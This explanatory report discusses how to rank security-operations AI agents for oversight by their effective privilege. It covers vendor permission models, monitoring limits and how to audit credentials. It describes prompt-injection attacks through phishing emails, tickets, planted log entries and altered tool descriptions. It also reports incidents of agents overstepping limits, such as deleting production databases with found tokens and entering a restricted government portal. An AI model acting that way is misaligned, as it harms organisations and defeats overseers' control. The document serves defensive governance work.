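# Ranking AI agents in security operations for oversight by what they can access and change

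## What AI agents do in security operations

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Security teams now run many of these agents. Some only read records of network activity. Others can rewrite firewall rules, cut computers off from the network or give people access to systems. Any of them can make mistakes, and attackers can manipulate them, but a security team has limited time to watch its agents. Ranking agents by what they can access and change is a way to decide which ones to monitor most closely, restrict most tightly and review first.

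### The team and its systems

Microsoft defines a security operations centre (SOC) as a centralised team that monitors, detects, analyses and responds to cybersecurity threats and incidents. Much of the work is sorting alerts, and most SOCs have too many. Microsoft, which sells an agent for this job, describes analysts spending disproportionate time filtering out noise while real attacks wait or go undetected.

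Alerts usually come from a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects activity logs from computers, applications and network devices in one place. It then applies rules and a baseline of normal activity to find what looks unusual, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. A SIEM monitors only the systems whose logs it receives. If an organisation sends it logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage user accounts, the SIEM can miss activity on the other two.

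An endpoint platform lets staff monitor laptops and servers and act on them from one console. Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Connector* lists commands that an outside program can send to Microsoft's endpoint platform. Some look up a device or its alerts, while others isolate the device from the network, restrict which applications may run on it, or remove it from the platform.

A firewall uses rules to control which traffic may pass between a trusted internal network and the outside. Identity and access management systems, such as Microsoft Entra, establish who a user or program is and what it may use. The right to change firewalls, endpoint platforms and identity systems matters so much because they all belong to the control plane, the systems that decide what other systems and users may do.

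People send each other requests as tickets. For example, staff can request new firewall rules through the ticketing product described in ServiceNow's *Exploring Firewall Audits and Reporting*. In a conference talk, Cisco (2025) showed a post by a member of a team that manages firewalls for many customers. The customers open tickets to request permissions, the team configures them, and eventually there are too many rules for anyone to manage easily. People like to automate this sort of repetitive work.

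### From playbooks to agents

Automation that changes systems is older than AI agents. Many SOCs run a platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), often linked to the SIEM, the firewalls and the endpoint platform. People write a playbook for a particular kind of event, and when that event occurs the platform carries out the steps, such as quarantining a system, blocking traffic or revoking a credential. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt services. However, a reviewer can read every step of a playbook before it runs.

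An AI agent does not follow a fixed script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by agencies from five countries, describes agents that accept underspecified goals, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and plan how to reach them. The plan may include steps that nobody wanted. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. A reviewer therefore cannot know in advance what an agent will do, but can establish which actions it is able to take from how the organisation has connected it.

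An AI agent connects to other systems through tools, application programming interfaces (APIs) and credentials. A tool is an operation that the agent may call, such as "search for a computer", along with a description that the model uses to learn what the operation does. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A credential is the password, key or token sent with a request to show which permissions the sender holds.

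Suppose an alert about a laptop starts an agent. The model receives the alert and a list of its tools, and picks the search tool. A connector sends the search and a credential to the endpoint platform's API, which checks the credential's permissions, and the result goes back to the model. The model then picks its next tool, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished. If the list also includes an isolation tool and the credential permits isolation, the agent can disconnect the laptop from the network as easily as it looked the laptop up, unless somebody has added an approval step.

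The credential may belong to the agent or to a person. Microsoft offers both options for its Security Copilot agents. An administrator can create an identity for the agent and choose its permissions, or a user can connect an existing account, and the agent inherits that account's access while it runs.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike fixed playbooks. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because a model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of phishing emails with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) adds that such instructions can be hidden in help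 desk tickets, code comments and operational reports.

Tool descriptions can also carry malicious instructions. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) analyses an attack in which the outside maintainer of an approved tool redirects the agent by changing the tool's description. Every action the agent then takes looks legitimate, because the tool is approved and the data query runs with the analyst's permissions.

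SOC agents are particularly exposed to hidden instructions because their work is to read what attackers leave behind. An attacker writes the phishing email and often chooses the file names and user names that end up in the logs. Misuse does not always require hidden text, however. The five-nation guidance describes an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

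### What current products can read and change

According to Vakulov, SOC agents already classify new events, correlate records from different sources and start standard responses, up to isolating machines. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI computing company Cerebras, told SC Media that the real gains come from making sense of large volumes of logs. He considers AI counterproductive when teams move too quickly from detection to autonomous repair. An agent may identify an anomaly correctly but lack the business context to predict what a fix will break.

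Sources differ on how far products have moved from reading data to changing systems. According to OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, a short summary of a press report, attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Those tools could read data but not rewrite firewall rules, which the SOC agents now on the market can do. The summary adds that attackers have not yet exploited this ability at scale.

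Documentation from Cisco, a large maker of firewalls, supports only part of the claim. AgenticOps is Cisco's name for its AI-driven management of networks and firewalls. Cisco's *Frequently asked questions about AgenticOps* says that it does not change a firewall's configuration automatically and that a person must review and implement each change. Cisco's *Available agents in Agent Workforce* lists three agents for firewall work, including a firewall insight agent that analyses configurations, policies and device status, and a VPN agent that investigates faults in the encrypted links between sites and recommends repairs. Cisco's *How VPN agent works* tells the administrator to validate the impact of these repairs before applying them.

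The elephant flow agent goes further by drafting a firewall change. An elephant flow is a traffic stream so large that it slows a firewall down. After AgenticOps flags such a flow, the agent writes a trust rule for it, according to Cisco's *Elephant flow agent traffic congestion remediation*. Traffic that matches a trust rule skips deep inspection on Cisco firewalls, so a wrong rule weakens security. Under the procedure in Cisco's *Configure elephant flow remediation workflow*, a person reviews the proposed rule and its effect on shared policies, then either cancels it or approves it and deploys the update to the affected firewalls.

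Cisco intends to loosen this arrangement. Its *From AIOps to AgenticOps* announces agents that go beyond recommendations and take autonomous action, and its *From Signal to Action* describes networking agents that "recommend or execute actions through governed workflows". Cisco also already offers a plugin, described in *Automation Tools and AI Agents*, that gives the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex skills for operating the firewall manager through its command line and scripts. These agents use an API token and work outside the guided conversation in which the elephant flow agent waits for approval, so the organisation has to decide where a person must approve their changes.

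CrowdStrike, which makes the endpoint platform Falcon, leaves more to the customer. Through Falcon's API a program can run commands on live computers and contain compromised ones, according to CrowdStrike's *API Reference*. To connect agents to the platform the company published CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp*, a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI models. The connector groups its tools into modules, and CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* gives the read and write permissions that each module needs. A selection shows how closely the two sit together:

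| Module | What an agent can read | What an agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Computers and their protection status | Tags that sort computers into groups |
| Firewall Management | Firewall rules and rule groups | The same rules and groups |
| Policies | Prevention, firewall and response policies | Create, update or delete them |
| Exclusions | Exceptions to detection and monitoring | Create, update or delete them |
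| Quarantine | Records of quarantined files | Release or delete the files |
| Fusion SOAR | Automated workflows and their results | Run a workflow on demand |
| Spotlight | Known vulnerabilities | Nothing |

Some of the changes have larger effects than they appear to. Editing a computer's tags can change which group it belongs to and therefore which policies protect it, according to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*. The tool that runs a workflow can take any action the workflow's author included. The Hosts module, however, has no tool for isolating a computer, although the underlying API can do so.

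CrowdStrike's *CLI Commands* documents a read-only mode that withholds from an agent every tool that makes changes, but this mode is off by default. All modules also load by default, and an administrator who enables a module for its search tools also exposes any tools in it that make changes. The agent's credential is a separate limit, and its permissions do not always match the tools. The module for searching CrowdStrike's SIEM requires a write permission, as does the module that runs read-only commands on computers. An agent whose tools only read may therefore hold a credential that permits more than reading.

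CrowdStrike has since limited the connector to security and dependency fixes, and recommends a hosted successor to most teams. In the successor, an agent's access to tools follows the Falcon roles that the customer already manages, and Falcon's audit log records what the agent does. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role-based access control* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a user who may not isolate an endpoint cannot get an agent to isolate it either. The same agent can therefore do more for a senior administrator than for a junior analyst.

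Microsoft's agents differ in how much they can change. One writes briefings on current threats, and Microsoft lists only read permissions for it. The Security Alert Triage Agent also mostly reads data, including the content of emails when it handles phishing reports, but it has permission to manage alerts too. When it judges an alert to be a false alarm, it marks it as one and resolves it without waiting for an analyst. It leaves alerts that it judges to be real open for an analyst. It does not change computers or firewall rules, but if it mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, the alert leaves the queue of open work.

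Another Microsoft agent works on conditional access policies, the rules that set when and how people may sign in. According to Microsoft, the agent cannot create new policies by default, but an administrator can allow it to create them in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without blocking anyone. Microsoft also says the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves the suggestion.

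The tools that administrators switched on, the credential those tools use and any approval step are a much better guide to what an agent can do in a given organisation than the product's name and category.

### An invented fleet

Consider an invented organisation with 10,000 computers, whose SOC runs four agents. Together they form its fleet:

| Agent | Systems it works with | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
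| Log summariser | SIEM, ticketing | Reads all security logs and writes summaries into tickets |
| Endpoint responder | Endpoint platform | Isolates any of the 10,000 computers |
| Firewall agent | Ticketing, firewalls | Reads tickets; adds, disables and deletes firewall rules |
| Access approver | Identity and access management | Grants other identities temporary rights and changes nothing else |

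The security manager has time to review only one of the four agents this week and must decide which should come first. There is a case for each. The endpoint responder could halt the whole company in minutes by isolating computers, though staff can release them again. The firewall agent could open the network to the outside, and it acts on tickets that many people can write. The access approver doesn't touch computers or firewalls, but the identities it grants rights to may include the other agents. The log summariser reads more text that attackers can influence than any of the others, and its summaries go into the tickets that the firewall agent reads, even though it looks the most harmless.

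## The argument for giving the most privileged agents the most oversight

One common answer to the security manager's question is to start with the agents that can do the most. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. What an agent can do limits the harm it can cause directly.
2. No one can guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. It may make a mistake, an attacker may manipulate it, or it may pursue its task by means that nobody approved.
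3. People with the skill to oversee agents are scarce.
4. So oversight should go first to the agents that could do the most harm.

Oversight here means people reviewing an agent's permissions, approving its actions, reading its records and investigating when something looks wrong. The argument for giving privileged agents more of it is that they can do more damage, even if they misbehave no more often than others. Two agents running on the same model may make the same misjudgement, but only an agent with firewall access can open the firewall as a result.

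### Privilege as a limit on harm

Connected systems enforce the limit in the first premise by rejecting any request that the agent's credential does not permit, however badly the agent behaves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

Telling a firewall agent never to delete a rule makes deletion less likely, but the agent can still delete rules if its credential permits it. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, makes this point in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* and advises companies to put guardrails in the systems an agent connects to as well as in its instructions.

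The premise covers only direct harm, but an agent can also cause harm through the people or agents that act on its output. Suppose the log summariser wrongly reports in a ticket that an intruder's address belongs to a trusted supplier. An analyst may then allow the traffic, or the firewall agent may read the ticket and add a rule allowing it. The summariser's own permissions don't limit this harm, because the analyst or the firewall agent makes the change.

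Public records include cases of people acting on bad output from AI systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems. In 36 of them a person acted on a system's output, and 31 of those ended in actual harm. The share is probably this high because few people report bad advice that did no damage.

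A person or agent with privilege still has to make the change. In the supplier example, a reviewer who checks new firewall rules could catch the error wherever it began. Watching the privileged agents therefore also covers part of the indirect harm. It misses cases in which the summariser leaves an attack out of its summary, because then there is no change to review. A ranking by privilege needs a correction for agents whose output others rely on.

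### Why no one can vouch for an agent

Mistakes seem to account for more of the recorded harm than attackers do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these cases the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the public report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

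The team then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models through them. Each had a matching version without the hazard given as the cause in the original report. In the Replit case, the matching version gave the agent's tests a temporary database. Depending on the model, agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. Every scenario comes from a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in everyday work. They do show that current models still make mistakes that have already been in the news.

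Other collections also show that agents can do damage without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues list 92 such failures, 87 of which caused harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and classes 158 as confirmed harm. Most of those reports concern coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, so they are only indirect evidence about agents in a SOC.

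Agents also reach their goals by means that nobody approved. In June 2026 an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including its non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident, the agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, using a sign-in saved in the browser. They did not enter it in any of the 30 control runs.

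The evidence on manipulation is weaker than one well-known figure suggests. A headline on OODA Loop linked "AI security tools" to a count of more than 90 organisations. The count comes from CrowdStrike (2026), whose February 2026 press release mentions only generative AI tools. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system for building software, to npm, a public library of code, in August 2025. The packages used AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code.

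These were general AI tools, not security tools, and the count of 90 covers only CrowdStrike's own customers. The count is also weak evidence about agents misled by hidden text during their normal work, because the attacker's code was already running on the computer before any AI tool received a prompt. On security agents, the report mentions only one reported phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse AI-based email triage, and CrowdStrike judges that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. Attackers have begun to try this, but the figure of 90 does not show how often they succeed.

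### When a modest agent may matter more

An agent's risk depends on both how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is, and agents differ in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log summariser goes wrong 20 times a year at a cost of $5,000 each time, or $100,000 a year. If the access approver goes wrong once in 50 years at a cost of $2 million, its average cost is $40,000 a year. On these figures, the summariser deserves more attention.

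A log summariser is exposed to attack through the logs it reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack that steers agents through text planted in security logs.

Nobody knows whether the access approver fails once in 50 years or once in 10. If it fails once in 10 years, its average cost rises to $200,000 and the order reverses. Published incident data cannot establish which rate is correct. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates, because it does not show how many agents ran without trouble. They also did not analyze the privilege of agents' tools, because too few sources reported it.

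The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of failure is hard to judge even for a closely studied model. The worst of the five models made the reported mistakes less than twice as often as the best, while the presence of the hazard raised the rate at least eighteenfold. An organisation would therefore have to know about the hazards around an agent to estimate how often it will fail, and the damaging ones are often those that nobody had noticed. An agent's permissions are much easier to look up.

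Average harm also doesn't reflect how long staff have to respond to each agent's errors. Twenty small errors over a year give them time to notice a pattern and correct it, but a single grant of administrator rights to an attacker may leave them too little.

The likelihood of harm should still count when agents could do similar amounts of it. Nobody can measure that likelihood well, but an organisation can see how much text from outsiders an agent reads and how many people can send it requests. The firewall agent and the access approver can both do serious damage, but the firewall agent's open ticket queue is a reason to review it earlier. A very exposed agent may even need to rank above a somewhat more powerful one that hardly anyone can influence.

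### Whether software can watch every agent equally

Some evidence suggests that organisations do not check everything their agents do. In a poll by ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and governance professionals, only 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, and another 26% said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. The poll does not show that a shortage of staff is the reason, since some organisations may have decided that the actions need no approval. The workload is likely to grow. *The State of the Agent*, by Rubrik Zero Labs, found that 86% of IT and security leaders expect the spread of agents to outpace their company's guardrails within a year, although Rubrik sells tools for controlling agents.

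A sceptic could reply that software can monitor every agent. An organisation can log all the agents' actions and have a program look for anything unusual. Adding another agent to such a system costs little, so the organisation would not need to decide which agents deserve more monitoring.

Logging all agents is sensible and takes so few resources that rank hardly matters, but somebody still has to review what the monitoring finds. Suppose the four agents in the invented fleet take 5,000 actions a day and the software flags 2% of them. Reviewing those 100 flags at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours, or the full working day of two analysts. If the SOC can spare only one analyst, it has to choose which flags to examine first, and the agent's privilege is a good basis for choosing.

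Software can also stop an agent without human help, but in a survey reported in Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, only 32% of organisations could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. Another 55% needed hours and manual steps. The survey covered only 202 technology and security leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, and Cequence sells products for controlling agents.

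Stopping an agent automatically is also riskier the more an organisation's defence depends on it, so the need for a person to make that decision grows. If software suspends the log summariser over a false alarm, the SOC loses a few summaries, but suspending the endpoint responder in the middle of an attack may help the attacker.

Keeping logs of what agents do does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. Zack Korman, who heads the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' recent intrusions into other organisations' systems but did not catch them.

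### What surveys show about privilege and incidents

If the argument is right, agents with more privilege should cause worse incidents. Surveys of companies provide some evidence of this, but most come from firms that sell products meant to address the problem.

In October 2026 the security company Illumio, whose software restricts which systems can connect to each other, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 70% of respondents said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. Illumio's *The Newsroom* also lists changing access permissions, which is the access approver's job in the invented fleet,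 among the things organisations are prepared to let AI do without human review.

Three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares reported that an agent had accessed data it should not have seen, or had started an action nobody had approved. While 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

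This is decent evidence that agents are gaining authority faster than organisations can trace what the agents do. It is of little use for estimating how much harm they cause, because a warning sign may involve no harm. The published results also do not compare agents that have more privilege with those that have less.

Teleport (2026), which sells identity controls for infrastructure, commissioned a study of 205 infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task.

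The gap is large but has several possible explanations. For example, organisations that use AI more heavily may both grant more access and have more incidents. Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, similarly reports an incident rate of 72% among organisations confident in their AI deployments, against 33% among the rest. He suggests that the confident ones have deployed more complex agents without securing them properly. Confidence itself presumably does not cause the incidents, and privilege may not either.

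The incident rates also appear to include both confirmed and suspected incidents. Pitts reports that 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure goes well beyond agents. It includes machine-to-machine communication and compliance automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

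The most important distinction for a ranking is between excessive permissions and powerful ones. An agent that needs to edit firewall rules is powerful even if it has only the permissions it needs. A calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings has excessive permissions but little power. Teleport's result therefore supports removing unneeded permissions more than it supports watching the most powerful agents most closely. It also concerns how many organisations had incidents, whereas the argument depends on how bad the incidents were.

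Other surveys have the same weakness, and their totals vary widely. The software company AvePoint found that 88% of organisations had a security incident with agentic AI in the past year, according to SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*. In the Cequence survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but only 29% reported a measurable effect on the business. The vendor Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs and found that an AI system was linked to an insider incident at 95% of their companies. Help Net Security points out that this figure does not show how many of the incidents were serious.

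### The case for keeping agents away from privileged work

An organisation could also avoid the problem by not having privileged agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies published joint guidance in May 2026 advising organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Following this advice strictly would remove the endpoint responder, the firewall agent and the access approver from the invented fleet. It might also remove the log summariser, since security logs are sensitive, which would leave few agents to rank.

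The advice is reasonable because removing an agent's access prevents the harm even if nobody is paying attention, while oversight works only if the overseer notices the problem in time. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, goes further and advises against using agents in cyber defence at all. It argues that human oversight is not enough because people under time pressure tire of approval requests and stop examining them.

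Oversight can still help. When Wang and colleagues tested safeguards on their rebuilt incidents, the five models caused no harm if a user had to confirm the action. This kind of experiment cannot show how carefully a busy analyst would read the hundredth request of the day, so it only partly addresses the institute's concern.

The six agencies are also less strict elsewhere in the same guidance. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, temporary credentials for privileged actions, and separate domains for high-risk agents. These controls would be unnecessary if every agent did only low-risk work. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, omits the restriction to low-risk tasks from its summary and instead recommends against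 giving agents broad or unrestricted access. The agencies most plausibly mean that organisations should start with low-risk work, and that the other controls are for those that go further.

Early use of agentic AI is concentrated in systems that directly touch infrastructure and security workflows, according to Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026). Check Point (2026), which makes firewalls, found that 64% of enterprises had agents in pilot or production, and 12% had given them privileged access to core systems. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products, 14% of security professionals said they let AI take some remediation actions independently in their SOC, and another 70% said they let it act with human approval.

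Speed is one reason to accept the risk. According to CrowdStrike, criminal attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to other systems, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The security chiefs in the Trellix survey said they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. These are different kinds of incident, but an agent that isolates a computer at once could stop some attacks that a person would reach too late. The six agencies ask organisations to put containing risk ahead of gains in efficiency, but in a SOC a slower response is itself a security risk.

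An organisation that accepts the agencies' advice in full still has to work out which of its agents are low-risk and which of the others to withdraw first. The agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is much of the work of ranking the agents.

Their advice does change what should happen to the agents at the top of the list. Before assigning anyone to watch the access approver, the security manager should ask whether it needs to grant administrator rights at all. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, recommends a similar first step to teams already running agents. They should pick the agent that can reach data they must not lose, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. In the invented fleet, that agent might be the log summariser, which can read every security log but cannot change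 firewall rules.

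## What an agent's privilege is and how to establish it

An agent's privilege is the set of actions its credentials and tools allow it to take. One reason to rank agents by privilege is that an agent's permissions are easier to look up than its likelihood of failure. However, an agent may be able to use permissions that its settings page doesn't list.

### Granted, inherited and effective privilege

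Granted privilege is the set of tools and permissions written into the agent's own configuration. For example, Microsoft says its Identity Risk Management Agent has permission to read risk detections, sign-in and audit logs, and user information.

Inherited privilege comes from the account an agent runs under, which may be a person's account or a service account, which belongs to a program. According to older Microsoft documentation, the company's conditional access agent ran with the permissions of whichever user had enabled it, so two customers with the same settings could have agents with very different permissions. Microsoft now gives each new installation its own identity by default. It also advises against setting up the agent with an account that has to activate its role on request, because sign-in may fail without standing permissions. This advice steers customers towards accounts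 that hold their permissions all the time.

Effective privilege is everything the agent can actually do, including through shared credentials and any others it can find. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a similar notion as the set of all pairs of an operation and a resource on which the agent can perform it, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Pairs are useful because permission to edit rules on a test firewall is very different from permission to edit them on the main firewall.

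An incident in April 2026 shows how far effective privilege can exceed the other two. A coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and hit a credential mismatch. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an API token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion destroyed the production database. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the team had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting provider Railway, confirms that Railway's API accepted the request because the token was valid. Railway later recovered the data.

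Nobody had given the agent this token. A review of the agent's configuration would have missed it, and the team would have given a wrong answer if asked what the token was for.

An agent labelled "read-only" may also have a credential that lets it make changes. Suppose a team uses that label because the agent's job is to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Parkinson and colleagues explain that this job needs two tools, both of which only read. But if the user connects the agent with a classic access token that has GitHub's broad "repo" scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

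An administrator could hide all but the two reading tools, but the token would still permit writing. The agent cannot write if the connector keeps the token out of its reach, but if it can run commands on a computer that holds the token, it can send a write request straight to GitHub. Some CrowdStrike modules only search or read but require a write permission, and whether an agent could use that permission to write also depends on where the credential is kept.

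### How agents end up with too much privilege

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An agent can become one when a user with less access gets it to act for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that the person who makes a request, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. A service that checks only the credential will accept the action even if the person had no right to request it.

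*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company agent that can read all the company's source code. A developer without access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and so can an attacker who has taken over the developer's account. In the invented fleet, the firewall agent may be a confused deputy for anyone who can open a ticket. The agent's own access stays the same, but many more people can use it. The less privileged user can also be another agent that influences a more privileged one.

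One remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which limits the agent to what the requesting user may do. Goel notes that these tokens need extra infrastructure to manage and can hinder work when their scope is narrow. They also help less against prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues treat as another kind of confused deputy. If a senior administrator asks an agent to read a malicious email, the agent can follow instructions hidden in the email using the administrator's authority.

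Permission creep expands an agent's access more slowly. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the issues it finds, so it grants more write access than it intended and moves on. Temporary access with no expiry date has the same result. Creep is hard to spot because each addition may look reasonable. Access to email, files, tickets and code may seem low-risk when each system is considered separately, but nobody has approved what the agent can do with all of them together.

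When several agents share a credential, each has the permissions that the most demanding agent needs. Staff also find it harder to tell from the logs which agent acted, and they cannot revoke the credential without stopping every agent that uses it. Even agents with separate permissions may depend on one secret. According to the security firm Compass Security, a "blueprint" in Microsoft's identity system holds the credentials for a whole group of agents, so an attacker who steals them may be able to affect every agent in the group. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that connectors concentrate privilege in a similar way. An attacker who compromises a server that offers many tools gains the permissions of all those tools.

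A connector can also change after the organisation approves it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a connector that only reads today may offer a write action after an update, and recommends blocking new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. The new action will fail if the agent's credential permits only reading, but if the credential already permits writing, the update lets a previously read-only agent make changes. This is a good reason to remove unused write permissions even when no current tool can use them.

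### Establishing effective privilege

A security team can establish what an agent can do in six steps, each of which has blind spots:

1. **List the agents and their owners.** OpenAI recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. An article from ISACA warns that IT departments do not know about most agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to compare their register periodically with the agents that are actually running. This comparison can still miss an agent that an employee runs under a personal account, because its activity looks like the employee's.

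2. **Trace every credential.** The team finds out which account each tool signs in with, then searches the files and settings that the agent can read for other keys and passwords. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs without safeguards. The search misses credentials that turn up later, such as a password that someone pastes into a ticket.

3. **Expand each role into actions.** A name like "Operator" reveals little. The team needs the full list of actions, including those that come from group memberships and from automated workflows the agent can start. Goel gives the example of a confined agent that triggers a software release workflow, which then runs with production credentials that the agent lacks. This step relies on documentation, which may be wrong or incomplete.

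4. **Test the credential in a safe environment.** A tester gives a copy of the account the same roles in a test system and tries actions outside its stated purpose. A test like this could have exposed the PocketOS token. But nobody can try every action, and the test system may differ from the real one.

5. **Compare the result with logged use.** Large gaps are normal. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Logs cannot show what an agent could have done, however, and a permission that nobody has used for a year may be essential in an emergency.

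6. **Record the gap.** The record sets out what the configuration permits, what the agent can do and what it has done. It becomes wrong as soon as somebody changes a role or updates a connector.

The register describes the log summariser in the invented fleet as an agent that reads security logs and writes tickets. Suppose it also runs commands on its server to sort and count log entries, and the server holds the credential for the agent's service account. Two years ago, an engineer gave this account an administrator role while connecting the SIEM to the identity system, and then forgot about it.

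Tracing the credential leads to the service account, and expanding the account's roles turns up the forgotten one. In the test system, a tester uses a copy of the account to make a dummy user a firewall administrator, and it works. The logs for the past 90 days show nothing but reading and ticket writing. The record looks like this:

| Action | In the agent's configuration | Agent can do it | Used in the past 90 days |
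|---|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reset passwords | No | Yes | No |
| Assign roles, including firewall administrator | No | Yes | No |

The log summariser now ranks above the firewall agent. It can take control of the firewalls by making an account a firewall administrator, and it can take over other systems in the same way. It also reads text that attackers write, so an attacker could trigger such a takeover by planting a log entry.

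Removing the role is sensible because the summariser doesn't need it. The summariser then ranks below the firewall agent, but perhaps not immediately. OpenAI points out that tokens already issued can remain valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. The security manager should therefore have the old tokens revoked and the test repeated before moving the summariser down the list.

### Why least privilege is harder to apply to agents

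Least privilege is the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. For a fixed program, a developer can read the code to see which operations it performs and permit only those. A developer cannot list an agent's operations this way because a language model, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, "represents all possible programs at once".

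The GitHub agent needs only read access to summarise issues. Its next task may be to fix a failing build, which means changing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Permissions that cover all three tasks are too broad for any one of them. Narrower permissions lead to frequent approval requests, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of such requests. Many of those approvals may have been reasonable, but frequent requests also cause the fatigue that the AI Now Institute warns about.

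Permissions also show little about what an agent has been asked to do. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

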